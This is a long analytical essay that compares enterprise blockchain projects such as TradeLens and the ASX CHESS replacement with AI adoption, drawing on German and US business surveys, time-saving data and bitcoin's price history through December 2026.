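HFS Research, an analyst firm, blamed paper bills of lading, the documents that describe a cargo and its destination. Many governments did not recognise digital versions, so even a company that wanted to use TradeLens for everything could not. Najat (2025) put more weight on unclear governance, weak participation and worries about confidentiality. These explanations are compatible, and none involves a software fault. Maersk called the platform viable, and it probably was. Rivals would have been just as reluctant to join a platform built on an ordinary database, and the same laws would have applied,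 so the blockchain added cost without removing the main obstacles.

### The Australian exchange

The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) did not need to recruit rivals because it already ran CHESS, the system that clears and settles Australian share trades. CHESS works out who owes what, then exchanges the shares for the money. It was about 20 years old when ASX began looking for a replacement in 2015. Santander expected shared ledgers to save banks money by 2022 in areas including securities trading.

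ASX invested A$14.9 million in Digital Asset, an American blockchain company, in January 2016 and increased its stake that June, according to Investor Daily's *ASX to replace CHESS with blockchain software* (2017). In December 2017 ASX, by then both a customer and a part-owner of Digital Asset, announced that it would replace CHESS with the company's technology (ASX, 2017). ASX's chief executive, Dominic Stevens, expected customers to develop new services and cut their costs. iTnews' *ASX faces $20.5m penalty for failed blockchain-based system replacement* describes the planned system as a permissioned distributed ledger, which here means a permissioned blockchain.

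ASX's CHESS replacement was due to start in April 2023. By December 21, 2021, the project was behind schedule and ASX rated it "red" internally. But on February 10, 2022, ASX told investors that it was "progressing well". Six weeks later ASX warned of a probable delay, and on November 17 it paused the project. These dates come from *ASX admits misleading conduct relating to CHESS replacement project* (2026), published by ASIC, the Australian securities regulator. ASX wrote off A$245 million to A$255 million (A$172 million to A$179 million after tax), according to Mondo Visione's *CHESS Replacement* (2022).

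ASX paused its CHESS replacement after a review it had commissioned, Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022). Much of the trouble came from the time the system's machines took to agree on each change. If three trades change a broker's holding in a mining company almost at once, an ordinary database can update the holding three times in quick succession. In the new system, each change had to travel from the application through another computer to the ledger, where several machines agreed on it, and then back. If three changes were on their way together, the first to arrive succeeded, and the others failed and had to start again because the holding had changed.

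The engineers tried to avoid this by grouping trades into batches. But the software limited batch size, and if only part of a batch went through, staff might have to repair the record by hand. In tests, settlement runs of more than 100,000 transactions failed.

ASX got little in return for the delay, because it remained "the central source of truth and final arbiter of outcomes". Brokers saw the records as they stood at a given moment, much as they would with a database. The project should have stopped at Wüst and Gervais's third question, since ASX was a trusted record keeper that was always online.

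The project had problems besides the blockchain. Accenture praised the quality of the code but found serious gaps in testing and project management, and ASX and Digital Asset disagreed about how much work was finished. ASX also kept procedures that nobody had adapted to a system of many computers, because it wanted to spare brokers disruption. Fixing the known faults would have affected about 45% of the functions already delivered. A year later ASX hired Accenture to help build the replacement, so Accenture had something to gain from a change of course, though it may not have known that when it assessed the project.

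That replacement is a product from Tata Consultancy Services that was already running in Finland, South Africa and New Zealand, according to ASX (2023). iStart's *ASX BaNCS on TCS for Chess replacement* describes it as a more traditional database. The clearing half began operating on April 20, 2026, and ASX's *CHESS Public Roadmap Update Report* (2026) schedules the settlement half for 2029. ASX expected the clearing half to cost up to A$125 million and the settlement half A$270 million to A$320 million, according to Penny's *ASX unveils CHESS stage 2 plan as costs mount* (2024). The conventional system will therefore cost more than ASX wrote off on the blockchain and arrive six years after the blockchain was due. Replacing a stock exchange's central records is hard with any technology, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole loss to blockchain.

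The Federal Court later fined ASX A$20.5 million for the "progressing well" announcement and ordered it to pay A$3 million towards the regulator's costs, according to ASIC's *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *Australia’s ASX says ‘turning point’ reached after trading outages* (2026) that the regulator has also ordered ASX to hold an extra A$150 million in capital after a series of outages and settlement delays.

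The US state of Vermont gave up on blockchain sooner than ASX, and presumably after spending much less money. *Why Blockchain Fails* (Roberts, 2016) reports that the state tried using a blockchain to track land titles but soon stopped because the technology was too complex for an in-house record system. As with ASX, people already have to trust a state that runs its own land records. Roberts also reported from a bankers' event in November 2016, 13 months before ASX chose its blockchain, that banks, too, would probably keep existing software for their internal records.

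### The misquoted 90%

Articles about the end of the blockchain boom often give a failure rate of 90%. For example, *Artificial deja vu*, an article in the Indian newspaper DT Next, said that about 90% of business blockchain solutions "failed by mid-2019" and used this to warn readers about AI. It gave no source.

The number probably comes from Gartner's June 2019 forecast that companies would have to replace 90% of their blockchain platforms by 2021. Gartner expected the platforms to become obsolete because the market was young and fragmented. A company could replace its platform without giving up on blockchain, by moving its register to a newer one.

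By the time DT Next reported Gartner's forecast, it had become a finding, "replacement" had become "failure", and the month of the press release had apparently become the date by which the projects had failed. Gartner had not counted any failures. The TradeLens, ASX and Vermont projects can't be used to estimate a failure rate either, since they are well known partly because they failed.

The mistake matters for AI because people use the 90% figure as a base rate, a starting estimate of how often new business technologies fail, but it was a guess about how quickly software would become outdated.

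### What survived

The blockchain applications that lasted mostly deal in things that exist on the blockchain itself. NEXT lists lending platforms, prediction markets and liquid staking. In liquid staking, users who lock up tokens for proof of stake receive another token that they can sell while the originals are locked.

Blockchain lending works because a smart contract holds the collateral. A borrower might deposit ether worth $150 and borrow $100 in stablecoins. If the ether's value falls to $120, the contract sells it and repays the lender, who does not need to know who the borrower is or take anyone to court. Most people borrow because they have no savings, so such a loan is no use to them.

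In another example from Wüst and Gervais, a designer who publishes the hash of a drawing on a public blockchain can later prove that the drawing existed on that date, but not that she drew it.

NEXT describes prediction markets such as Polymarket as fully self-contained, but a bet on an election runs into the oracle problem. Someone has to report who won, and users have to trust that person or the procedure for settling disputes. These markets still work because many bets are on public events that anyone can look up, unlike the contents of a sack of beans.

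NEXT also counts tokens that represent bonds and money market funds, from firms such as BlackRock, JPMorgan and Franklin Templeton. The blockchain records who holds each token, but ordinary law still determines what the holder owns. The trusted intermediaries remain and have a new way to move their assets.

### Which obstacles AI shares

The obstacle that delayed TradeLens most, the need for other firms to join, is largely absent from AI. A lawyer who uses a language model to summarise a contract saves time right away, even if no other lawyer uses one. Some uses do depend on others. For example, an agent that books freight with ten shipping lines needs all ten to let it into their systems, and they may be as wary of its owner as they were of Maersk. But most current uses start with one person or one firm, so AI can spread without an industry-wide agreement.

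Unlike a blockchain, AI does not need many computers to agree, and it is not meant to replace a trusted record keeper. But just as a company could use an ordinary database instead of a blockchain, it can sometimes use ordinary software instead of AI. A spreadsheet, for example, is better than a language model for adding up invoices.

The oracle problem has a closer counterpart in language models, which can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, just as a blockchain stores false entries as faithfully as true ones. In both cases a person may have to check. Checking a record of coffee in a warehouse means going to the warehouse, while checking a summary of a contract means reading the contract.

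Whether AI saves time depends heavily on how long it takes to check the output. Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to write a report by hand. With a model, she spends 5 minutes on instructions and 15 on checking, and still has to write one report in five by hand. Her average is 5 + 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 minutes, a little over half the original time. If checking takes 45 minutes, the average is 62 minutes, which is longer than writing by hand. Better models reduce the number of reports she has to redo, but she saves the checking time only if she is willing to trust the output without checking it.

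DT Next reports that Klarna, a payments company, replaced 700 workers with a chatbot and later rehired people for customer support after satisfaction fell. The case shows how a firm can count the savings on wages before it knows the cost of the errors. It is weak evidence of what chatbots can do now, because the article is careless about blockchain and Klarna used earlier models than today's.

### Rules and judgement

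According to NEXT's March 2026 article, the blockchain projects that survived automated the "settlement layer", the rules of the form "if X, then Y", but not the "judgement layer", the decision about whether X should happen at all. Smart contracts could encode rules well, but they did not displace lawyers, because agreements get their force from courts and laws outside the code. NEXT applies the same division to AI, forecasting that machines will take over checkable work and people will keep the decisions that somebody must answer for, such as whom to hire or which patients need urgent care.

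NEXT accepts that AI can produce an answer to such questions. Its argument is about accountability, so it would still hold if the models improved greatly.

The strongest reply is that a company can delegate work and still be accountable for it. Banks already use software to score loan applications and remain answerable for the results. In the 2026 ASX judgment, the court fined ASX because it had made the announcement, even though Digital Asset was building much of the system. Justice Markovic wanted the penalty to deter other companies from misleading the market about their projects, "including where the completion of that project involves third parties". If a company can delegate work to a supplier and keep the liability, it can in principle do the same with a model.

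NEXT could answer that the person who is liable has to understand what she is signing. The ASX project also supports this, since Accenture found that ASX and its supplier had conflicting views of the project's progress. Supervision takes time, which limits how much anyone can sensibly delegate.

Both sides can therefore be right about who signs and still disagree about how many jobs remain. A bank with 20 loan officers might keep all of them if reviewing a model's recommendation takes as long as judging the application from scratch. If a review takes a tenth of the time, two officers could be responsible for the same number of loans.

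## Measured use of blockchain and of AI

Germany's ifo Institute, an economic research body in Munich, asked the same companies about both technologies. In June 2023 it added questions on blockchain, AI and cloud computing (renting software, storage and computing power over the internet) to its monthly business survey, which receives about 9,000 replies from manufacturing, services, trade and construction. According to the institute's *Cloud Computing in Use at 46.5% of Companies in Germany*, companies answered "in use", "planned", "under discussion" or "not a topic" for each technology, and ifo weighted the answers before publishing the shares.

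| Technology and year | In use | Planned | Under discussion | Not a topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain, 2023 | 3.2% | 3.7% | 18.7% | 74% |
| Blockchain, 2024 | 3.1% | 4.1% | about 20% | about 73% |
| Cloud computing, 2023 | 46.5% | 11.1% | 18.2% | 24% |
| AI, 2023 | 13.3% | 9.2% | 36.7% | about 40% |
| AI, 2024 | 27% | 17.5% | about 35% | about 20% |
| AI, 2025 | 40.9% | | | |
| AI, May 2026 | 54.5% | 16% | 22% | 8% |

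Where ifo published only three of the four shares, the fourth is 100% minus their sum. Digital Money Box's *Blockchain Stalls in Germany as AI Adoption Surges, Survey Reveals* gives the split between companies using blockchain and those planning to. The AI figures for 2025 and 2026 come from *KI-Nutzung in Unternehmen* (Wessollek, 2026), and the remaining answers for 2026 from osna.fm's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Surges in German Business Sector*.

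PwC expected most businesses to be using blockchain in some form by 2025. In 2024, about one German company in 32 was using it. The share using AI passed half in 2026. It rose by 13.7 percentage points in the first year, 13.9 in the second and 13.6 in the third, so growth has been nearly linear so far.

The "planned" column also lets readers compare each year's plans with the next year's use. In 2023, 22.5% of companies used AI or planned to, and 27% used it in 2024. The combined share of users and planners was 44.5% in 2024, and 40.9% of companies used AI in 2025. Most companies that planned to adopt AI seem to have done so, or other companies adopted it instead. For blockchain, users and planners together made up 6.9% of companies in 2023, but only 3.1% used it in 2024. Either the planners had not started using it, or about as many companies stopped using it as started.

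### What ifo's figures can bear

The Hanseatic Blockchain Institute, which had an interest in the technology, commissioned the 2023 questions. It would have welcomed a higher figure for blockchain, so its sponsorship is unlikely to explain why the figure was so low.

The weighting raises the AI figure somewhat. In May 2026, 67% of large companies used AI, against 51% and 47% in the two smaller size classes. Nearly all companies belong to the smaller classes, so a plain count of companies would give about 50%. The overall figure is 54.5%, so large companies must carry at least a fifth of the weight. Weighting could not have raised the blockchain figure much, because only 4.6% of large manufacturers and 5.4% of large service companies used blockchain in 2024, according to the ifo Institute's *Blockchain Technology in Use or Planned at 7.2% of Companies in Germany*.

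A bigger problem is that each company decides for itself what "in use" means. A factory with cameras that detect faulty parts would say yes, and so might an office where two people draft emails with a chatbot. What people mean by AI has also changed since 2023, when ifo described it as systems that analyse large amounts of data to make quick decisions. Many managers now think first of chatbots, and some of their existing software has gained AI features. Part of the growth may therefore come from companies relabelling what they do, but this is unlikely to explain most of it, since the share in the main construction trades rose from 7.1% to 39.8% in three years.

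Other German surveys agree on the direction but give different levels:

- ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, found 12% of companies using AI in 2023, close to ifo's 13.3%, in ZEW's *AI Adoption Stagnates in German Companies*. ZEW thought the result surprisingly low, since the share had been 11% in 2021.
- Bitkom, the association of the German digital industry, reported a rise from 20% to 36% in the year to September 2025, in Bitkom's *Durchbruch bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025). A year later it found a majority for the first time, as Schäfer, in *Bitkom-Umfrage*, reported.
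- IAB, the research institute of the German employment agency, counted 24% of workplaces using generative AI in 2025, in IAB's *Generative KI in deutschen Betrieben* (2026). Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or other content, so the figure leaves out older kinds of AI.

The German figure for AI use in 2025 was between 24% and 41%, depending on what the surveyors counted. Statistik Austria (2026), the Austrian statistics office, gives a European Union average of 8% in 2021 and 20% in 2025. A single number quoted without its source could therefore be off by nearly a factor of two, but none of these surveys shows AI use as low as blockchain use.

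Blockchain use can also be measured without a survey. Researchers at ZEW, the Technical University of Munich and the University of Mannheim searched the websites of about 1.4 million companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland for words related to blockchain, then trained a language-processing model to classify from the surrounding text whether each company used the technology or only mentioned it. Less than 1% actively used it, according to ZEW's *Blockchain Still Only a Niche Technology*. This figure may be too low because some companies may use a blockchain without advertising it. But the study also counted all companies equally, while ifo gave large companies more weight, so the result is compatible with ifo's 3%.

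### How blockchain reached 65% and 81 out of 100

Figures published during the boom were much larger. In 2018 the market research firm Juniper Research announced that 65% of companies with more than 10,000 employees were "considering or actively engaged in" deploying blockchain, up from 54% a year earlier (Unlock Blockchain, 2018).

The phrase combines two very different groups, because a company can consider a technology by holding one meeting about it. Juniper also found that nearly a quarter of the companies considering blockchain had got beyond a proof of concept, a small test of whether something works at all. If that held for the very large companies too, about 16% of them were at least running trials. Companies of that size make up a tiny part of the economy, and those with a blockchain project may have been more willing to answer a survey about blockchain.

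ifo's own data produce the same effect. In 2023, 25.6% of German companies were using, planning or discussing blockchain, eight times the 3.2% that used it. The wording of its press releases differed as well. The findings on the two technologies appeared as the ifo Institute's *Blockchain Technology in Use or Planned at 6.9 Percent of Companies* and the ifo Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Use at 13.3% of Companies in Germany* (2023). A reader comparing the headlines would conclude that AI was about twice as common as blockchain, when it was four times as common.

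Bitkom's *Mehr Unternehmen beschäftigen sich mit Blockchain-Projekten* (2023) similarly reported that 5% of German companies used blockchain and 16% were preparing to introduce it. The 16% was made up of 7% that were implementing or testing the technology and 9% that were still gathering information.

The other famous number is the research firm Blockdata's finding that 81 of the world's 100 most valuable listed companies used blockchain. According to Forkast's *81 of top 100 companies use blockchain technology, Blockdata research shows*, 16 of the 81 were only doing research and 65 were developing something, including 27 with a live product.

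Even the count of 27 companies needs careful interpretation. It included Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent, which sold blockchain services to other companies, and offering a service does not show that any customer depends on it. A company with hundreds of thousands of employees could also be counted for a single live product. And the 100 most valuable companies are not representative of companies in general. They can afford to try many new technologies, so their interest in one is weak evidence that a medium-sized freight company will want it.

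Counting interest as use overstates AI adoption too, but by much less than it used to. In 2023, 59.2% of companies were using, planning or discussing AI, about 4.5 times the share using it. In 2026 the figure was 92.5%, or 1.7 times the share using it. For blockchain the ratio rose from eight in 2023 to nearly nine in 2024. A sceptic could fairly have said in 2023 that companies talked about AI much more than they used it, but use has since grown faster than interest. That did not happen with blockchain.

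Consultancies still publish broader measures than actual use. KPMG's *Generative AI in the German economy in 2026* (2026) reports that 98% of companies rate AI as relevant to their business model, an opinion that a company can hold without ever having used AI. In the same survey of 480 decision-makers, less than 1% of companies had fully integrated AI into their core processes. KPMG reported both numbers, but someone who wants to sell an AI project will quote the first. Blockchain showed a similar gap in Bitkom's 2023 survey, where 54% of companies called it an important technology for the future, more than ten times as many as used it.

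### Why American surveys range from 18% to 78%

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. Between 17% and 20% did from December 2025 to May 2026, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). That is about a third of ifo's figure for May, and American companies are unlikely to be that far behind German ones.

The survey's design is much of the answer. The Bureau asks only about the past two weeks, so a company that uses AI once a quarter for its accounts will usually answer no. It also counts every firm equally. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees and about 57% have fewer than five. Small firms use AI less, so they pull the average down.

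The wording of survey questions also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", so a furniture maker who wrote advertisements with a chatbot could truthfully answer no. The Bureau then changed the question to cover any business function. The national share rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. In manufacturing the share rose by 7.5 points, or 159%, although factories can hardly have changed that much in two months. If the old and new series are joined, most of the jump in adoption between them comes from the new wording.

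Even so, firm size and survey wording do not explain the whole gap with Germany. Among American firms with at least 250 employees, 37% reported using AI, while 67% of ifo's large companies did. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares the United States and Europe using surveys of both workers and firms, and finds that differences in the workforce and in the mix of firms account for an important share of the gaps between countries. Comparing an American survey of firms with a German one that asks a different question cannot separate those causes.

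Surveys inside the United States differ by even more. Allen compared three of them from the end of 2025:

| Survey | Who answers | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | firms of all sizes | firms using AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | firms of all sizes | workers whose firm uses AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | workers aged 18 to 64 | workers using generative AI for their job | 41% |
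| Survey of Business Uncertainty | senior executives | workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | senior executives | workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

The second row comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Census Bureau economists and others. The second and last rows both give the share of American workers whose firm uses AI, at about the same time, yet they differ by 46 points. Allen's view that the surveys differ mainly because they sample different firms and count different units therefore looks incomplete.

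Differences in the survey questions probably explain much of the remaining gap. The executives received a list of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and "other", and a firm counted as a user if its executive ticked any of them. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, and that firms answering the Census Bureau may still assume it wants only substantial use reported.

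The Census figure of 32% seems too low for some purposes. If 41% of workers use generative AI for their jobs, then at least about 41% of workers work at firms where somebody uses it. The true share must be a good deal higher, because not everybody at such a firm uses it. If half the staff at these firms did, the share would be 82%, close to the executives' figure of 78%. So 78% is believable as the share of workers at firms where someone uses AI for something, and 32% as the share at firms that have made it part of a business function. Bonney and colleagues found firms whose workers used AI although the firm had not adopted it, and firms that had adopted it although their workers did not use it for their tasks.

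Another weakness of the Census survey is its low response rate. The Bureau contacts about 1.2 million businesses, and in the winter of 2025 to 2026 around 10% replied, or some 117,000. With so many replies the random error is tiny, but nobody knows whether the 90% who didn't reply use AI as often as those who did. If only 12% of them did, the true national figure would be below 13%, but they could just as easily use AI more than the businesses that replied.

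Ramp, which sells corporate cards, measures AI adoption by what firms buy. In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026), it put the share of businesses using AI at 46.6%. Ramp had complained for nearly a year that the Census wording was too narrow, and the jump after the wording changed supports that complaint. But its data cover only businesses that chose its card, which may be younger and more technical than the average American firm. Ramp also benefits from the impression that businesses are adopting AI quickly.

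Payment is a stricter measure of adoption than reported use, and it gives a much lower figure for Germany. IAB's *Art des betrieblichen Einsatzes von KI* (2026) found that 45% of the workplaces using generative AI had spent money on it in the previous financial year. Since 24% of workplaces used it, only about 11% of all German workplaces had paid for it. The other users relied on free tools. In ifo's more recent survey, almost three quarters of AI-using companies used paid external tools, so paying has probably become more common, though ifo's weighting favours large companies.

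### Having a tool, using it weekly and relying on it

Surveys of workers measure AI use better than counts of firms that have adopted it, because a firm can own a tool that hardly anyone opens. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that the share of employed Americans who use generative AI for their job rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share fell to 31% at the end of 2024 and has risen every quarter since.

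A smaller share, 39.2%, had used generative AI for work in the past week in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?* (2026) on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. Daily use is much rarer. In November 2025, Allen found that 41% of workers used generative AI at all, 35% had used it in the past week, and 12% had used it every day.

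In the same survey, workers used generative AI for 6.3% of their working hours in the second quarter of 2026 and said that it saved them 2.2% of all working hours. If the people who had used it in the past week work average hours, they used it for an average of about 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week, or 16%, and saved a little over two hours. Averaged over all workers, the saving is about 53 minutes a week.

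These time savings are workers' own estimates, and people are poor at guessing how long a task would have taken without help. Saving time also does not necessarily increase output, since a worker who finishes an hour early may spend that hour on something of no value to the employer.

Most of the growth in generative AI use at work came from new users. The share of workers using it each week rose by 39% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The share of weekly users' hours that involve it rose by only about 11%, from 14.5% to 16%. If AI were becoming indispensable to people's work, weekly users should have increased their use faster.

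Bick and colleagues similarly found that AI use is widespread but, so far, shallow across jobs and tasks. In a column that Equitable Growth reprinted in September as *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), they reported that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. Among individual job tasks, more than 40% have at least a fifth of workers using AI, but fewer than 3% have at least half.

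Firms show the same pattern. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI applied it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to assist people with tasks, and 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. A firm relies on a technology if its work would stop or get much worse without it. No survey measures that directly, but an average firm that uses AI in two or three functions could probably manage without it for a week.

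Workers and managers can also give different answers about the same company. According to Industrial Production's *Only one in five employees uses AI regularly*, an ifo study found that only 20% of employees use AI regularly at work, often on their own initiative. ZEW's *Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI* (2026) helps explain how that fits with the figure of 54.5% of companies. ZEW surveyed about 1,500 German companies in March and April. Among manufacturers, 30% provided generative AI to staff, 23% explicitly allowed it without providing it, 39% tolerated it without clear rules, and 8% banned it. Two months later, ifo found AI "in use" at 58.7% of industrial companies. Some of the difference comes from older kinds of AI, such as quality control on a production line, but some companies must be counting AI that employees use on their own initiative.

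Employees can start using AI without their company investing in it, which is one of the clearest differences from blockchain. Thomas Niebel of ZEW points out that companies used to have to invest heavily before they could bring a new digital technology into their work, which let them control who used it. Now any employee can open a chatbot, whereas a clerk at a shipping line could not have started using TradeLens, the freight blockchain of Maersk and IBM, on her own. A company that answered "in use" about blockchain had probably spent a substantial amount on it, while a company that answers "in use" about AI may have spent nothing. The 3% of companies using blockchain may therefore have committed more per company than the 54.5% using AI, but the gap between the two figures is too wide for this to reverse their order.

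One measure of individual blockchain use is the roughly 600 million downloads of crypto trading apps that Cornelli and colleagues estimated for the two price booms. That total includes people who bought $50 of ether and never opened the app again, and people who traded every day without ever paying for anything in tokens. Bick and colleagues apply a stricter standard to AI, measuring whether people used it for their work last week and for how many hours. By that standard, most of the people behind those downloads would not have counted as blockchain users.

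### AI trials that firms abandon

Reports that a large share of AI projects fail can lead readers to compare AI with blockchain, as Gartner's misquoted 90% does. A failure rate means little unless the reader knows what counted as a trial, what counted as failure, and how long the firm waited before deciding.

Suppose 100 firms each try five AI tools and keep one, which their staff use every day. The failure rate is 80% if it counts the tools that firms dropped, and zero if it counts the firms that gave up on AI entirely. If it counts the tools that did not raise profit within six months, it could be 100%. Any of these figures could appear in a headline as the failure rate of AI trials.

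The price of a trial also affects how to interpret its failure. ASX, the Australian exchange, wrote off about A$250 million on its blockchain project, and a firm that abandons a project of that size has usually found a problem with the technology, whereas a firm that cancels a few chatbot subscriptions after a month has learned which chatbot it prefers. Sensible firms should expect a high failure rate from cheap trials, because they can use them to try things that will probably not work.

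Adoption surveys do not count abandoned trials, but their results limit how many firms can have given up on AI altogether. ifo counts the companies that use AI now, so a company that has stopped leaves the total. That total doubled from 2024 to 2026, which means far more companies started using AI than gave it up. The Census Bureau is stricter and counts only use within a two-week window, so a firm that tried AI in January and dropped it in February is not counted in March. The share of firms using AI still rose from 17.7% in January 2026 to 21.7% in July, according to WeWork's analysis of the Census data in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* (2026).

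A four-point rise in the share of firms using AI could mean that 4% of firms started and none stopped, or that 10% started and 6% stopped. In the second case, a third of January's users would have stopped by July. The Census Bureau could measure how many firms started and stopped, because it surveys the same firms every 12 weeks for a year, but the national shares it publishes every two weeks show only the net change.

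American firms' use of AI has also roughly matched their plans, which makes it unlikely that many are giving it up. At the beginning of 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and Allen found that actual use matched those plans by the end of June. In the winter of 2025 to 2026 firms expected the share using AI to reach 22% within six months, and by July it was 21.7%. If many firms were trying AI and then dropping it, use should have fallen short of plans, as it did with blockchain in Germany.

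## Prices as evidence of progress

Surveys of use take months to run, and estimates from American surveys differ by a factor of four. The price of bitcoin is available at any moment and undisputed, so during the blockchain booms many people treated it as a measure of the technology's progress. Whether a price can measure progress depends on what buyers expect to get for their money.

### What a buyer pays for

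Someone who buys an asset and sells it a year later receives whatever the asset paid out during the year, plus the resale price. So:

price today = (expected payout + expected resale price) ÷ (1 + required return)

The required return is the yearly gain that buyers require for tying up their money and taking the risk. Suppose a share in a toll bridge pays 5 a year, and buyers require 10% and expect to resell the share for 105 after a year. They will pay (5 + 105) ÷ 1.1 = 100. If traffic doubles, the payout and the price rise. Buyers therefore have a reason to find out about the traffic, so the price is evidence about the bridge.

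Bitcoin pays no income, so a buyer's return depends entirely on the resale price. If buyers require a 10% annual return and expect a price of 110 next year, they will pay 100 now, however the technology develops. If they come to expect 165, the price rises to 150 without any change in the network.

Next year's buyers must then expect a further 10%, and so must the buyers after them. This cannot go on forever, because an asset that gains 10% a year in a world economy growing by 5% doubles relative to that economy about every 15 years. But the limit is far too distant to restrain anyone buying today. All the bitcoin in existence was worth less than 1% of world output in early December 2026, so at that pace it would take more than a century to equal a year's output.

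*Is Bitcoin Really Un-Tethered?* (Griffin and Shams, 2019) cites a model of bubbles in which investors buy because they expect to sell to someone who values the asset more highly.

Defenders of tokens reply that a token can be useful in itself. Banknotes pay no interest, but people hold them because they can spend them. The formula should count this usefulness as a kind of payout. If the ability to send money abroad without a bank is worth 3 a year to someone holding 100 in bitcoin, she needs a resale price of only 107. Some people clearly value this ability. Griffin and Shams mention an estimate that 44% of bitcoin transactions are associated with illegal activity, where a bank transfer is a poor substitute for bitcoin.

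The reply is sound, but testing it requires measuring payments, which makes the price less useful as evidence. For example, stablecoins are the tokens most widely adopted as a means of payment, yet the price of a working stablecoin stays at a dollar however many people use it.

### Bitcoin's price from 2009 to December 2026

The first published exchange rate, in October 2009, was 1,309.03 bitcoins to the dollar.

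| Date | Price of one bitcoin | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | $0.00076 | |
| January 2017 | $900 | over a million times higher |
| December 2017 | $19,891 | 22 times higher |
| Low after the 2017 boom | $3,200 | down 84% |
| November 2021 | $69,000 | 22 times higher |
| October 2025 | above $126,000 | up 83% |
| November 20, 2026 | $56,085 | down 55% |
| December 5, 2026 | below $42,000 | down at least 25% |

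*Tether Connection Puts Bitcoin at Risk*, an interview with Griffin by his business school, Texas McCombs, gives the 2017 peak and the low that followed. Slashdot's *Bitcoin Drops to $56,085, a Two-Year Low, in Worst Month Since 2022* (2026), which quotes Bloomberg, gives the October 2025 peak and the November 2026 price.

Bitcoin's latest fall began with news about technology. On December 2, the US National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive networks to move quickly to stronger encryption, after AI companies had reported weaknesses in some systems now in use. Bitcoin fell almost 14% the next day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). On December 5 it fell below $42,000, its lowest price since January 2024, according to Cabral's *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow* (The National, 2026). Reports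 from that day put the low anywhere from about $43,300 to under $41,000.

Facts about a token's technology can therefore still affect its price through the expected resale price, even if the token has no payouts. Suppose a token trades at 100 today because buyers expect it to sell for 110 next year. If they then see a 20% chance that someone will break the encryption and make the token worthless, the expected resale price drops to 88 and today's price to 80.

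It is unclear how much traders knew. The companies had not disclosed their discoveries, and three US agencies, including the NSA, said jointly that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption. Borrowing probably made the fall steeper. A trader who puts up $10 and borrows $90 to buy $100 of bitcoin loses the $10 if the price drops 10%. The exchange then sells the bitcoin automatically, which pushes the price down further. Traders closed positions worth $1.86 billion within 24 hours, nearly all of them bets on a rise, according to CFi.CN's *比特币暴跌至2年多新低* (2026), a Chinese financial report.

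Bitcoin had already lost more than half its value before the warning, although the network did the same job throughout those thirteen months. Its price was therefore a poor measure of how good blockchain technology was.

### How a rising price brought in buyers

In 2017 bitcoin's price rose more than twentyfold. Google searches for "bitcoin", "blockchain" and "cryptocurrency" closely followed the price and peaked in the same month. "Bitcoin" was the second most searched news term of the year, after Hurricane Irma, according to *Riding the Mania of Blockchain* (2019), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post in which Stephanie Cheng and three co-authors summarize their own research.

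Forecasters treated bitcoin's price as evidence of blockchain's progress. The World Economic Forum measured that progress by dividing the market value of bitcoin by world output, so any rise in the price counted as progress. Banks forecast the price itself, and their forecasts tend to move with it. Standard Chartered halved its 2027 bitcoin forecast to $100,000 in December 2026, when the price had roughly halved in a month, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). The bank's stated reason was that a network without central management might be slow to upgrade its encryption. The new forecast still required the price to more than double.

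The coverage and the forecasts brought in new buyers. When demand for copper rises, mines produce more of it, which limits the price increase. Bitcoin's rules prevent this by making the mining puzzle harder when more people mine. The number of new coins stays the same, so the extra demand only raises the price. The higher price then led to more coverage.

The loop can start because of good news about the technology or for little reason. It doesn't require anyone to lie or to know how well blockchains work.

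### Companies that added blockchain to their plans

Shares in ordinary companies offer a cleaner test, because the date of an announcement is known and the rest of the business stays the same. Cheng and her co-authors searched the reports that American listed companies filed about important events between January 2009 and June 2018. They found 736 reports, from 224 companies, that mentioned blockchain, bitcoin or cryptocurrency, and had enough data to study 82 of those companies.

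The researchers read each company's first such report and sorted the companies into two groups. "Existing" companies had a record in blockchain or a serious commitment to it, such as a product or an acquisition. "Speculative" companies, 77% of those that filed, had neither and wrote vaguely about future plans. They then compared each share's return around the filing with the return they would normally have expected.

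Shares in speculative companies jumped when the companies announced blockchain plans, but most of the gain disappeared within 30 days. Shares in existing companies hardly reacted, perhaps because investors already knew about their projects. The largest price rises therefore followed the announcements that contained the least information. The first reactions were also stronger when bitcoin had been rising, even though its price was unrelated to the companies' plans.

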